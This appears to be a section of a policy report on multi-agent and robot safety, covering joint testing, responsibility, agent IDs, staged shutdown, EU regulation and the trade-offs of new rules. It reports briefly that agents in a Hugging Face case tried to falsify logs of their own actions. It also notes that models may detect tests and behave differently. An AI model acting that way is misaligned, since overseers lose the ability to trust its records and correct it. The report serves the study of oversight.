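The advice to test agents together fits the experiments in which harm came from how agents affected one another. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty types of agent form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test on each task. Casper and colleagues therefore also mention limits that apply to any combination, such as a cap on the number of agents or successive delegations. They consider practices for groups of agents one of the less mature parts of agent safety, and note that companies may not want to expose their agents to a competitor's tests.

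Alt and colleagues want to test real robots early because they expect advanced models to recognise a simulation as a test and behave differently in it. Real tests cost more and cannot ethically include many dangerous situations, so developers would probably still need simulations for cases such as a child running in front of a robot. The post announces a laboratory, Convergent Robotics, to do this kind of adversarial testing, but gives no results from it.

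Tracing responsibility is difficult because some failures have no single cause. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as free text but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office, so it books business class from the wrong city. The chatbot left out a fact, the booking agent guessed, and the company let them exchange free text. A form with required fields would have made the booking agent ask for the missing details.

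Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to have a permanent ID, while Casper and colleagues point out that many agents exist only briefly, which makes permanent credentials impractical. The two ideas can be combined if each temporary credential can be traced to a permanent owner. Logs also need protection from the agents they describe, since agents in the Hugging Face case experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions.

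Perlo and colleagues suggest equipping robots with a recorder that saves what the sensors detected and, if possible, the model's reasoning in the minutes before an accident. The recording could show whether a robot failed to see a person or saw them and moved anyway. The recorder would also store images from people's homes, which intruders might steal.

Stopping one agent may leave others working on tasks it handed out. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a system that tracks all delegated tasks and can stop them too. Casper and colleagues describe a graded response, in which an operator first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down only if necessary. They also describe ways to reverse a group of actions together, which could restore deleted files but could not undo the leak of a password.

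Who can stop a group of agents depends on who governs it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet in an open environment that nobody runs. A warehouse owner can stop its own fleet, but four companies operating robots in the same port would need to agree on who may stop all the robots. On a public street, there may be nobody with that power. The situation can also change unnoticed, for example if a customer starts using an agent to contact a company's chatbot.

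Alt and colleagues describe a further dilemma with robots. Without a permanent network connection, stopping or changing a fleet may require visits to many homes, hospitals and warehouses, but an attacker may be able to use such a connection. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous, because a drone that switches off in the air will fall. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place and shut down.

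### Which rules apply by the end of 2027?

The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers many kinds of robot, but not self-driving vehicles or aerial drones. Perlo and colleagues report that it addresses emergency stops and machines whose behavior changes as they learn, and forbids a robot to act outside its defined task and area. That last rule suits a warehouse robot better than a humanoid sold for any household chore.

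The regulation also treats several machines as one product if somebody arranges and controls them to work as a whole. A warehouse fleet under one orchestrator might therefore need a safety assessment as a group, but robots from different companies that meet on a pavement would not.

The EU's AI Act places duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Casper and colleagues explain that these include automatic logs, monitoring after sale and a way for people to interrupt the system. Alt and colleagues write that most advanced physical AI falls into this class, but that good technical means of meeting the requirements do not yet exist. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

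Perlo and colleagues say the Machinery Regulation contradicts the AI Act because it requires makers to keep certain safety data for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. The conflict seems small, since keeping the data for a year satisfies both laws. Their concern that the overlap makes the rules confusing is more convincing.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more directly relevant to flaws such as UniPwn. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to design new products securely and provide security updates. These requirements could reduce the risk of mass hijacking, even though the law is not specifically about robots.

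Rules for vehicles and drones offer models for tracing responsibility. Perlo and colleagues describe how the UK's Automated Vehicles Act makes an authorised company responsible for a car while it drives itself, and how drones in the US must broadcast their identity and location. A similar rule for delivery robots would let a passer-by find out whom to contact about a robot blocking the pavement.

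The EU provisions described here cover software agents from different companies less well. Each company may have duties for its own system, but none of the provisions expressly requires companies to test their agents together. According to Casper and colleagues, China's internet regulator has called for a central register of agents, and the country has begun to develop national standards for agent IDs. A register would help identify an agent's developer but would not show how the agent behaves in a group.

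### The case against new rules

Existing practices may be enough if companies follow them. Vermeer and colleagues write that established methods for securing connected machines could reduce the risks from robots, and Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The Unitree attacks support this view, because checking that an update is genuine and protecting a digital key are routine security measures. On this view, regulators should enforce existing rules before writing special ones for robots or groups of agents.

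However, companies did not consistently use the methods that existed. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers need stronger incentives, which could come from liability, customers or law. Perlo and colleagues accept that customers might reward safe products, as Apple's customers reward privacy, but expect competition to push companies to release robots quickly. Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits strangers, such as safeguards that stop their robots from infecting other people's.

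Existing standards also have gaps that better enforcement would not close. Alt and colleagues point out that robot safety standards are mostly designed to prevent harmful collisions. A robot that gently hands a knife to a toddler could meet them, and so could two robots that are each safe alone but fail to warn each other about a hot pan.

New rules could come too early. If nobody knows how to test a group reliably, a certificate may only show that a company completed the paperwork. Vermeer and colleagues reply that makers can change their designs more quickly and cheaply now than they could once robots are widespread. This argument is stronger for basic features, such as a separate stop control, than for detailed tests that may soon be out of date.

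Specialisation may cost the most. A household that could have bought one humanoid might need separate machines for laundry, dishes and floors, and many small jobs would not justify buying a machine. More machines also mean more software to update, but each one could do less harm if hijacked.

The right choice of safeguards depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Suppose a restriction costs $100 a year for each of a million robots, or $100 million a year. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A requirement to verify updates could cost far less than $100 per robot, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it. A ban on general-purpose robots in homes could cost thousands of dollars per household in lost help, so justifying it would take much stronger evidence that a mass hijacking is likely.
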